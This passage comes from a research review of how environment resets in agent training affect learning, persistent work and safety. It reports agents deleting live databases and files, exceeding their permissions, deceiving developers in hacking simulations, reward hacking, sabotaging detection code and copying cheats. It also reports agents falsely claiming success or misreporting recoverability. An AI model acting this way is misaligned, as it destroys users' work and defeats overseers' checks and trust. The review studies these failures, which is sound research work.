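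The branching method of He and colleagues, mentioned earlier, starts its extra continuations at the steps of a first attempt where the model was least certain. It compares each result with the average of the others from the same state. This removes the luck of everything that happened before the branch. With K continuations, the variance of the advantage estimate falls by

K/(K − 1) × Var(V(s)),

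where V(s) is the expected reward from the state s at the branch. Suppose half of all attempts reach a state with an 80% chance of success and half reach one with a 20% chance. The rewards then have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from differences between the two states. Comparing only attempts that share a state removes that part, or 36% of the total.

On average, branching needed 1,840 updates to match the results GRPO reached after 3,000. Its final success rates were 4.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's on tests of shopping, household tasks and coding. Saving a state took 0.04 seconds in the shop and 1.9 seconds in the coding sandbox, and the snapshots added 0.6% to 4.2% to the time per rollout. He and colleagues say they gave each method the same amount of computing, but they describe 7 or 13 attempts per task for branching and 8 for GRPO, so the comparison may not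 be exact.

The choice of state also affected success on the shopping test. Branching where the model was least certain gave a success rate of 67.8%, branching at random steps gave 64.5%, and branching where the model was most confident gave 60.8%. The last was worse than not branching at all, because the alternatives were nearly identical.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses snapshots to score up to four individual decisions in each coding attempt. Suppose an attempt fails after the agent edits the wrong file at step 20. The trainer restores the sandbox to its state before step 20, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. If the new attempt passes, the original edit gets an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. If both attempts fail, the edit gets 0. A single comparison is noisy because the later steps also vary, but many comparisons show which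 kinds of decision tend to help.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared the snapshot method with GRPO on the same eight GPUs for the same 40 hours. GRPO completed 37,824 ordinary attempts, and its model solved 36.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The snapshot method completed 24,000 and spent much of its time on the extra continuations, but its model solved 41.7%. In shorter runs with equal compute, the snapshot method scored 36.2%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 34.4% for a method that used the same continuations only to replace failed attempts with successful ones.

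The snapshot method's advantage depended on keeping the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying states low. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled that overhead, the method's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%. When they quadrupled it, the score fell to 33.2%, slightly below GRPO's 33.4%. The break-even point therefore lay somewhere between two and four times the actual overhead, but the exact point is uncertain because they ran each setting only once and scores in similar runs varied by more than half a point. A faster snapshot system, such as the one Dong and colleagues built, would reduce the time needed to restore a state, but the agent would still take as long to continue from it.

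### When fewer resets pay

A simple rule shows when a longer reset interval is worthwhile. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to reach a given level of skill, c_s the cost of a step and c_r the cost of a reset. If resets come every T steps, training costs

N × (c_s + c_r/T).

Moving from an interval T₁ to a longer interval T₂ changes the steps needed from N₁ to N₂. It lowers the total cost only if

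N₂/N₁ < (c_s + c_r/T₁) / (c_s + c_r/T₂).

If a robot makes ten movements, or steps, a second and waits 80 seconds while a person tidies the table, each reset takes as long as 800 steps. With a reset every 80 steps, the robot practises for 8 seconds and waits for 80, so 80 steps take 88 seconds. With a reset every 320 steps, 80 steps take an average of 28 seconds. The longer interval saves time if the robot needs less than about 3.1 times (88/28) as many steps as it does with the shorter one.

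The limit depends on the price of a reset:

| Cost of a reset, in steps | Limit on N₂/N₁, from 80 to 320 steps | Limit on N₂/N₁, from 80 to 2,560 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 800 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| 8,000 | 3.9 | 24.5 |

If resets use no resources, a longer interval between them is worthwhile only if the agent learns in fewer steps. However many resources resets use, the limit never exceeds T₂/T₁, which is 4 in the middle column and 32 in the last.

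The reset-free methods in EARL fail this test on the peg task, however expensive resets are, because they never learned the task. VaPRL passes easily on the mug task, where it did better than conventional training with a thousandth of the resets. The CRONOS results don't give a value for N₂/N₁, since Wu and colleagues mostly compared success after training, not the steps needed to reach a given success rate. But resetting only lost scenes changes the calculation, because it keeps the resets that save the most practice.

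The same reasoning applies to methods that add resets. The branching method from He et al. needed 61% as many updates as GRPO, and each of its rollouts took about 4% longer on coding tasks. Multiplying these figures gives an expected training time of about 64% of GRPO's. In the coding experiments, branching took 47.6 hours to match the performance GRPO reached in 74.1 hours, which is also 64%.

For ordinary coding tasks, the rule strongly favours frequent resets. Suppose a sandbox takes 4.1 seconds to create and an attempt takes 17.4 minutes and fifty commands, in line with the typical figures given earlier. A reset takes about a fifth as long as the average command. Resetting after every ten tasks instead of every task would save sandbox time only if the agent needed less than 0.4% more steps.

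When a reset requires an expensive copy of someone else's system, practising without resets can take more extra steps and still be cheaper. Suppose developers use a copy for 200 tasks with 320 attempts each, and each attempt costs $2.30 to run. A $20,000 copy of a website adds $0.31 per attempt, so practising on the live site without resets is cheaper only if it takes less than 1.14 times as many steps. For a $300,000 copy of a product like Slack, the limit is about 3 times as many. Neither limit includes the cost of any damage the agent does while practising on the live system.

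## Whether skills learned with resets carry over to persistent settings

When every training task begins in a fresh sandbox, an agent never has to build on its own earlier work. It does in a persistent setting, where nobody resets the environment between tasks. An agent that looks after a company's codebase for a year, for example, may come across a repair that a colleague left half finished, or two reports of the same bug. Other people edit files while it works. Some of the code contains mistakes the agent made earlier, its notes may be out of date, and if it breaks something, it can't start again from a clean copy.

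According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), one risk of keeping notes between tasks is that a summary from months ago can outweigh newer evidence because the agent's search retrieves it more readily.

An agent could do worse in a persistent setting for three reasons:

- It may have had little practice at starting from unfinished or inconsistent work.
- Its errors may compound, because a mistake in one task becomes part of the starting state of the next.
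- It may use its memory badly, by losing useful information, trusting outdated notes or ignoring a correct record.

Developers could address the first problem by resetting to messier states, but the second may require training across several tasks without a reset.

### Work that is already half done

Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, tested how agents handle work that is partly done or inconsistent. They gave seven models 362 tasks involving email, calendars, task lists and files, which the models handled by typing commands. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did everything required in 45.3% of the tasks, but success depended heavily on the situation:

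| Situation | Tasks completed, across models |
|---|---|
| The work is already done | 90–100% for most models |
| A new entry would duplicate an old one | 95–100% |
| Someone stopped partway through | 17–90% |
| An existing entry is wrong and needs replacing | 0–17% |

In one replacement task, the entry for the next step in preparing a software release was out of date. The agent had to retire it, create a correct one and add a matching calendar event. Models often found the outdated entry but failed to make one of these changes. Across repair tasks, OpenAI's o3 earned 68% of the available credit but completed only 34% of the tasks. Results on interrupted work varied widely, depending largely on whether the model checked what was already there before acting.

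These models date from early 2026 or before, so the hard cases may be easier for newer models. Lai and colleagues compared different kinds of task, not clean and messy versions of the same task, so their results show which situations are hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from the messiness. Each task began from its own prepared copy of the environment, so an agent never had to deal with the effects of its earlier tasks.

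Newer agents still sometimes lose track of unfinished work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6%. Agents struggled most when they had to recover hidden information, track many items or resolve conflicts between sources. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a November test of 300 tasks, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five travel bookings, including a duplicate, and omitted one it should have made.

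### Agents that extend their own code

The best evidence of compounding errors comes from tests in which agents build on code they wrote earlier. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) divides each of 73 features from the histories of open-source projects into 2 to 10 stages. For one feature, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a command that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for uploading files. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each worked through a feature in one continuous session. Hidden tests checked every stage, but nobody told the agent the results or repaired its code.

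Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but ended with a fully working feature only 28.5% of the time. The best agent, Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Some of this drop is expected because more stages give an agent more chances to fail. An agent with a 62.7% chance at each stage would pass two in a row 39% of the time. On two-stage features, the agents succeeded 44.4% of the time.

The results after a failure are more informative. Agents passed a stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. A difficult feature could cause both failures, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents at the same stage of the same feature, and a gap remained (72.6% to 29.0%). Weaker agents might fail more often at both stages, but the original gap also appeared within each agent's own results. Language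 models that examined the records of failed later stages traced 72.9% of the failures at least partly to earlier defects. A human reviewer agreed with them on all 90 sampled cases.

A simple calculation shows how much such failures could cost. Let p be the share of stages an agent passes in the long run. If the two pass rates stayed constant, then

p = 0.702p + 0.226(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.43. If someone repaired the code before every stage, the agent would instead pass about 70% of stages. Such a repair would be a partial reset, because it would remove the agent's errors and keep its progress. The estimate assumes that the earlier failure causes the whole difference between the two rates, which is probably too strong.

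After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of those. In 367 stages, the agent's own last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 cases. This assumption is often safe in a fresh copy of someone else's repository, because the agent caused none of the existing faults, but it isn't safe when the agent wrote the older code. Training on fresh copies might encourage the habit, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

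Carrying code forward did little harm while the code was correct. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 67% to 78% of the time, with no decline at later stages, although the runs that reached later stages without a failure may have involved easier features. Memory also seems to have been a smaller problem in this test, since success among these runs was only 6.4 percentage points lower when the accumulated instructions exceeded 8,000 words than when they totaled 1,500 to 3,000.

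Code can also become harder to extend. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend them over a total of 196 stages. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the new requirements in 28.1% of stages, but met both the old and new requirements in only 14.8%. In 77% of runs across 15 models, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline. Projects written by humans also deteriorated, but less often and by less.

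These models are from spring 2026 or earlier, but *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) found a similar problem. Its benchmark has 69 tasks in which agents make 5 to 15 successive changes to one codebase. Models often pass individual steps but rarely complete a whole task. When agents fail, they have often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

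### The same tasks alone and in a stream

Running the same tasks both separately and together gives a more direct measure of what a shared environment costs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AOS-Bench*, did this with five agents. In the medium test, 10 tasks arrived over 20 minutes, and in the heavy test, 20 arrived over an hour. All the tasks shared one file system, four processors and 8 GB of memory. The table shows average scores, with partial credit for some tasks:

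| Model | Medium, alone | Medium, together | Heavy, alone | Heavy, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% |

Every agent did worse when the tasks arrived together, mostly because of how it organized the work. In the heavy test, agents lost most of the points on tasks that they never started, didn't finish by the time limit, or completed after using too much memory. Tasks that they completed normally accounted for at most 1.3 points of any agent's loss. Some agents worked on one task at a time and took no new ones in the meantime. Kimi K3 attempted the same set of 30 tasks three times and completed 30, 6 and 30 of them. In the attempt where it completed 6, it took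 only one task at a time.

None of the three explanations accounts for much of this. The tasks did not depend on one another, so an error in one was unlikely to spoil the next. Leftover files may even have raised some scores, because an agent could pass one task's tests with a file it had made for a similar task. Zhu and colleagues also gave agents more total computing resources when tasks ran separately. Their results show that handling many requests at once is a separate skill, which agents do not practice when they train on single tasks.

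### Remembering earlier tasks

Some studies reset the environment between tasks and let only the agent's memory persist. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods with three models on tasks from six benchmarks, comparing agents that kept lessons from earlier tasks with agents that kept nothing. Memory raised the success rate by an average of 1.37 percentage points when all the tasks came from one benchmark, 0.75 when agents worked through the benchmarks one after another, and 0.90 when tasks from different benchmarks were mixed.

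GPT-5.4, the weakest model tested, scored slightly lower on average with memory than without it in all three arrangements. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.0 to 2.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.9 to 1.8. Results also depended on the memory method. A method that put its lessons into the model's instructions gained 2.28 points with a single benchmark but lost 1.26 with mixed tasks. One that retrieved only the entries relevant to the current task gained 2.22 points with mixed tasks.

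Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, controlled which earlier tasks an agent saw. To find out whether task i helps with task j, they gave models a worked example of task i and measured the change in their score on task j:

M(i, j) = S(j given i) − S(j alone).

The value is positive if the example helps and negative if it interferes. Eight memory methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were then run through sequences of 100 tasks. In each sequence, most tasks either helped or interfered with one test task, which was repeated along the way.

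Each agent first had a short warm-up on helpful tasks. On coding problems, all eight methods later fell 0.8 to 14.3 percentage points below their post-warm-up scores when most of the history interfered. Five also fell below those scores when most of the history was helpful. Recent tasks had the strongest effect, so a few helpful ones could often undo earlier interference. Filtering which memories the agents used reduced forgetting in every case Yang and colleagues tried, which suggests that the agents had been using memories that did not suit the task.

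Memory is far more valuable when tasks share facts that the agent has to discover. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system. Each application kept its state from task to task, and its rules or structure changed without notice one to three times. The researchers ran every series of tasks twice, once letting the agent keep its notes and history and once clearing them after each task:

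| Model | Memory cleared | Memory kept | Memory kept, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |

The scores are out of 100. Memory helps so much partly because the tasks were designed with limited budgets, and an agent without notes could not rediscover everything within them.

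Agents were slow to replace outdated information in their notes, though they kept most of what was still valid. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery rules stayed the same. An agent could find the new folder and finish the task but leave the old location in its notes. Huang, Guo and colleagues followed cases in which an agent had correctly recorded the old information. Agents had recorded 21% of the new information after the first task that a change affected, and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the information that was still valid.

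An agent with an accurate record of its progress may still fail to follow it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents multi-step projects in which the user cancelled some steps and asked about others that were already finished. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B handled 38% of projects without a mistake. Adding an accurate checklist raised this to 55%, but the model still sometimes repeated steps that the checklist marked as done. The rate was 84% with a direct instruction each turn and 98% with software that blocked invalid actions. The differences shrank when the model could reason before each reply, so the problem may be smaller in newer models, which usually do.

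Summaries can turn a wrong guess into a fixed rule. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play 20 text games with unfamiliar rules several times each. In a game about combining ingredients, one agent wrote a rule after a failed combination that also excluded a successful one. With Kimi K3, keeping complete records of earlier games worked at least as well as every method that condensed them, but with Claude Opus 5, two of the condensing methods had slightly higher average scores.

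### Reasons to expect skills to carry over

Training with resets may matter less than these failures suggest. Before reinforcement learning, models learn from huge amounts of text from settings where nothing resets, such as code histories, bug reports and long email threads, in which people continue each other's work and repair old mistakes. Even in a sandbox that is reset after every rollout, an agent that runs a bad command at action 10 of 150 has to deal with the effects during the rest of the rollout.

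Agents also do a lot of real work in persistent codebases, although developers train them mostly in disposable sandboxes. Wang and colleagues cite data from 13,000 real coding sessions. In 37% of them, agents wrote nearly all the code that developers saved to the project. In *OS-Omni*, three leading models did better than people on Linux tasks, but the best results on iOS and macOS were 26 to 34 percentage points below human performance.

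But people often supervise real projects. A user who reports that yesterday's change broke the login page gives the agent the information that agents in *FeatureArc* lacked. Real projects can therefore go well even if agents seldom find their own earlier mistakes. This is consistent with the test results, in which current agents extend correct code and use valid notes well but are much worse at discovering that the code or the notes are wrong.

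### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation can be tested by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

| Compare | Keep the same | A gap would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A clean start and a mess that someone else made | Task and memory | Unfamiliar starting states |
| The agent's own earlier code and correct code | Task and memory | Compounding errors |
| Correct notes and the agent's own notes | Task and environment | Poor use of memory |

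No study described here makes the first comparison. Two benchmarks each provide half of the second. *EvoArena* (2026) replaces the agent's code with the correct version after every step, so the codebase grows but the agent's errors do not accumulate. *FeatureArc* leaves the agent's code in place. The two use different tasks, so their scores are not comparable, but Wang and colleagues have correct code for every stage, so someone could run both versions on the same features. Zhang, Kweon and Han come closest to the third comparison, because they gave the agent a record they knew was accurate.

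Other designs measure only the total effect of persistence. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares an agent that keeps its session and files through a series of research tasks with one that starts fresh on each task. Because both change together, the comparison can't show which one causes a difference in results.

These studies vary only how researchers test agents. None compares a language model trained with a reset before every task to a copy trained with rarer resets, so it is unknown whether resets cause any of the weaknesses. The robot experiments in CRONOS did vary training, and robots that had practised with rarer resets were better at doing several tasks in a row.

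A similar experiment with coding agents would need three copies of one model. At each training stage, the first would start from correct code, the second from whatever it had written at the previous stage, and the third from saved copies of flawed code. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes chains of proposed code changes, each building on or fixing the one before, that could supply the tasks. If the second copy became better than the first at extending its own work, practice without resets would have helped. If the third improved as much as the second, developers could get the same benefit while still resetting the environment for every rollout.

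## Whether agents trained with resets act safely where damage lasts

An agent can finish its task and still do harm. It might repair a login page and, while tidying up, delete a folder that a colleague needed. The next reset would restore the folder in a sandbox, but in a company's live files it may be lost permanently.

Resets could plausibly make agents more likely to cause lasting harm in deployment, because any harm they do in training is erased before the next attempt. They could also make agents safer, because an agent that cannot affect its later attempts has no reason to learn to manipulate them.

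### The argument that resets breed carelessness

The carelessness argument has four steps:

1. The grader checks only whether the agent completed the task.
2. The reset erases any other damage before it can lower a later reward.
3. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid such damage.
4. Deployed agents can do the same damage, and there it lasts.

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug in eight fresh copies of a repository. Four attempts succeed, but two of those also delete a folder of unrelated notes. Under GRPO, all four successes get an advantage of +1, and the update makes every action in those rollouts more likely, including the deletions.

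If care takes time, training can even favour carelessness. Let Δ be the gain in success rate from skipping safety checks, q the chance that skipping them causes damage the grader can see, and c the penalty for that damage. Skipping the checks pays whenever

Δ > q × c.

If an action raises an agent's chance of completing a task by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of causing damage, training discourages it only when the penalty for damage is more than half the reward for completing the task. Without a penalty, training favors the action however small the gain.

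The first step describes a common choice by developers, not a consequence of resetting. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the usual coding benchmarks compare the agent's work with a reference patch, so they cannot detect when an agent completes the task but also takes unauthorized actions elsewhere. But a grader can inspect what the agent left behind before the reset erases it.

The second step is correct if the reset is complete, but removing the reset would not necessarily give the agent a reason to be careful. Suppose the eight attempts share one copy of the environment, and attempt 2 passes but deletes something that two later attempts needed. Those two now fail, so two attempts pass instead of four. The group's mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and attempt 2's advantage rises from +1.00 to +1.73 because of the harm it did to the others. To train agents to be careful by letting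 damage carry over, the trainer would also have to add up rewards over several tasks, so that the attempt that did the damage loses reward for it.

Even then, the agent would lose reward only for damage that affects its own later tasks. If none of those tasks needs the colleague's folder, deleting it doesn't reduce the agent's reward, however long the environment persists.

The third step leaves out everything else that shapes a model. Models also learn from human writing in which people treat losing someone's data as serious, and developers train them directly to be cautious. Whether these influences are enough to make agents act safely where damage lasts is an empirical question.

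### The argument that resets protect

The protection argument rests on the earlier point that a complete reset removes any reward for influencing later episodes, so training never favours behaviour such as making users dependent on the agent. Leaks such as the shared package service at OpenAI weaken this premise, but the reasoning about incentives is sound where isolation is complete.

An agent trained with resets may still interfere with its future users and tasks, because some ways of influencing people pay off within a single episode. A customer-service agent can earn its reward in ten minutes by talking a simulated customer out of a valid complaint, and the same skill would work on a real customer for months. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes simulated hacking challenges in which Astra attacked open-source software outside its assignment.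 In some runs it invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions to gain trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. Other language models simulated every tool, so no real developer was involved. Still, an agent can find it useful to build relationships with people over time to complete a task that ends with the episode.

Deployment also adds ways to influence an agent that do not exist in training. Ding and colleagues explain that when an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer can mostly judge safety one episode at a time, by checking that the current prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. That reasoning fails once the agent keeps records. A stored credential may keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. A procedure saved from one success may run again where it no longer fits, and a malicious instruction saved in the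 notes during an ordinary conversation can take effect weeks later. An agent whose notes are erased after every attempt never practises handling these problems.

Both arguments could be right, since one concerns carelessness and the other manipulation. An agent trained with resets might be reckless with other people's files and still not try to influence its next user.

### Agents that destroyed live data

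In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

Similar accounts appeared in 2026. In April, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds. The company was PocketOS, and the agent had reportedly been working on a task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system (*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, 2026). In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a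 live database for a test one. Backups recovered only part of the data.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects accounts from several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol who reported losses that same month. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database when the model ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked to. In all the reported cases, the users had given the model full access with no sandbox. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and found a recurring mistake. The model tried to set up a temporary home directory by changing the setting that stores the home directory's location, then deleted the user's real home directory.

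None of these incidents shows that resets were the cause. Resets could have contributed, because the home directory in a disposable sandbox seldom holds anything of value and tests that wipe a database are routine, so training would rarely penalize either habit. But people who write scripts make the same mistakes without having learned in sandboxes. To show that resets were the cause, someone would have to find that a model trained without them, given the same access and the same request, would have kept the files.

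The incident counts don't give a rate either, because they don't include the tasks agents completed without harm. The security company Adversa AI lists nine public cases between June 2025 and July 2026 in which coding agents destroyed data, and estimates that about half happened because users had switched off safeguards. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from Cyera, which sells protection against such accidents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved.

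### How often agents overstep in tests

Benchmarks can measure how often agents overstep, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as overstepping. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts any change that the task did not call for. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs. On system tasks, they altered the environment in up to 53% of runs, for instance by installing packages or switching the repository to another version, and wrote unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79%. Grading the finished task did not detect any of these changes.

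The same agents almost never changed the code's public interface, meaning the names and inputs that other programs rely on, and the rate stayed below 5% nearly everywhere. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the carelessness argument were right, because a changed interface tends to break the tests while a stray script does not. The evidence is weak, though, because agents may have less occasion to change an interface than to write a draft script.

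*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting an outcome as unintended harm only if nobody asked for it, a careful agent could have done the task without it, and it has a credible consequence for safety, data or the user's control. Deleting temporary files that the agent created can be part of the task, but deleting other files in the same directory exceeds it. Most stray scripts would not count as unintended harm under this definition.

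Vague instructions add to the risk. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gave five combinations of agent and model operational tasks that left out details such as which system to change. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent went ahead, it changed the wrong object or acted more broadly or destructively than intended. Writing the limits into the prompt would probably lower such figures, but *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that a benchmark that does so measures whether the agent can match its actions to a list, rather than its judgment. Real users rarely write such a list.

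OpenAI tests its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, but each can be done safely. Users' agents normally also receive a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. The table gives the share of runs with an unintended outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
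|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy alone eliminated Sol's destructive actions in these tests and cut its unauthorized transactions by four fifths. Sol could therefore act carefully in many cases where it had not by default. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis that models misbehave in coding because they are overeager to finish and assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

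OpenAI also tested both models on more ordinary work, using 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. It gave each model the conversation up to the final turn and had it redo that turn with simulated tools. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%).

These rates are low for a single turn but not for an agent that works in one place for a year. If the turns were independent, an agent would have a 74% chance of at least one such act in 1,000 turns at Sol's rate and a 47% chance at Astra's. Without resets, the effects of such acts accumulate. In one of Astra's flagged turns, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions,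 and scheduled it to run. If nobody noticed, the helper would keep those permissions indefinitely.

### Training that made agents more careful

OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across edits the user had made during the task. A model might treat the unfamiliar changes as an error and revert them. To correct this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits in the middle of each rollout during reinforcement learning for GPT-5.2-Codex, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone (*Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, 2025).

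Training with a simulated user put other people's work into the environment and tied reward to preserving it, without carrying state over between rollouts. On a test of avoiding destructive actions, four successive coding models scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, the last being GPT-5.2-Codex. Its gain over the previous model was only 0.01, and OpenAI reports no version of it trained without the simulated user, so the effect of that training can't be separated from other changes.

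OpenAI later achieved larger improvements by training Astra to take care with consequential actions and follow the confirmation policy, and by changing the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. Without the policy in the prompt, Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes was 82% lower than Sol's. On an internal computer-use benchmark, OpenAI reports a drop of 89%, and a rate 74.7% lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

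Anthropic's models improved on a test of destructive actions in live production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was fairly confident that the worst behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview came from attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than from hidden goals. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the behaviour of Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, as slightly worse and reported that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

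These results are evidence against a strong form of the carelessness argument, that resets make it impossible to train careful agents. Developers have reduced measured recklessness several-fold, and at least one of their methods worked inside ordinary rollouts. The results are still consistent with a weaker form, that resets encourage carelessness and other training has to overcome it.

### Cheating that turns into something worse

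The protection argument holds only if agents don't acquire tendencies that training never rewarded. The clearest evidence that they can is an Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues from November 2025. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* is about reward hacking, which is earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

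The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the environments had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and feigned good behaviour. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

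Sabotaging a detector is an attempt to affect what happens later, and training had not rewarded the sabotage. An agent may therefore still care about later episodes even if it gets no reward from them.

The flaw was in the graders, and a persistent environment with the same graders could have taught the model the same behaviour, so the study is not evidence against resets themselves. The researchers had also deliberately made cheating easy to discover. The remedies they tested did not involve persistence. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats but not in agentic work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. The model still cheated, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because the model no longer learned to see itself as breaking the rules.

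### Cheating that spreads between agents

In that study, the habit was stored in the model's weights, but it can also spread without training, through what agents leave for one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, most of them using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

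Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file that showed what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence added to the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

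Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped most when it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the shared file did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did.

The results on new tasks bear most directly on resets:

| What the agent carried into a new problem | Cheated on the new problem |
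|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including an accepted cheat | 70% |
| The whole conversation, with no cheat in it | 32% |
| Only notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
| Only notes from an agent that had not | 32% |

Clearing the context by starting a fresh agent with written notes removed most of the effect. In another experiment, Vaid planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit does not always carry over to new tasks.

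The weights were the same throughout, so these experiments don't test the effect of training with or without resets. They show that a model that looks honest alone in a clean sandbox can behave very differently where other agents' work persists. It is uncertain how far this applies to other models, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also narrow, and cheating on a programming problem doesn't destroy anything.

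Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop it from spreading. The deletion would be a small reset during deployment, removing one piece of carry-over state.

### Agents that can recognize a test

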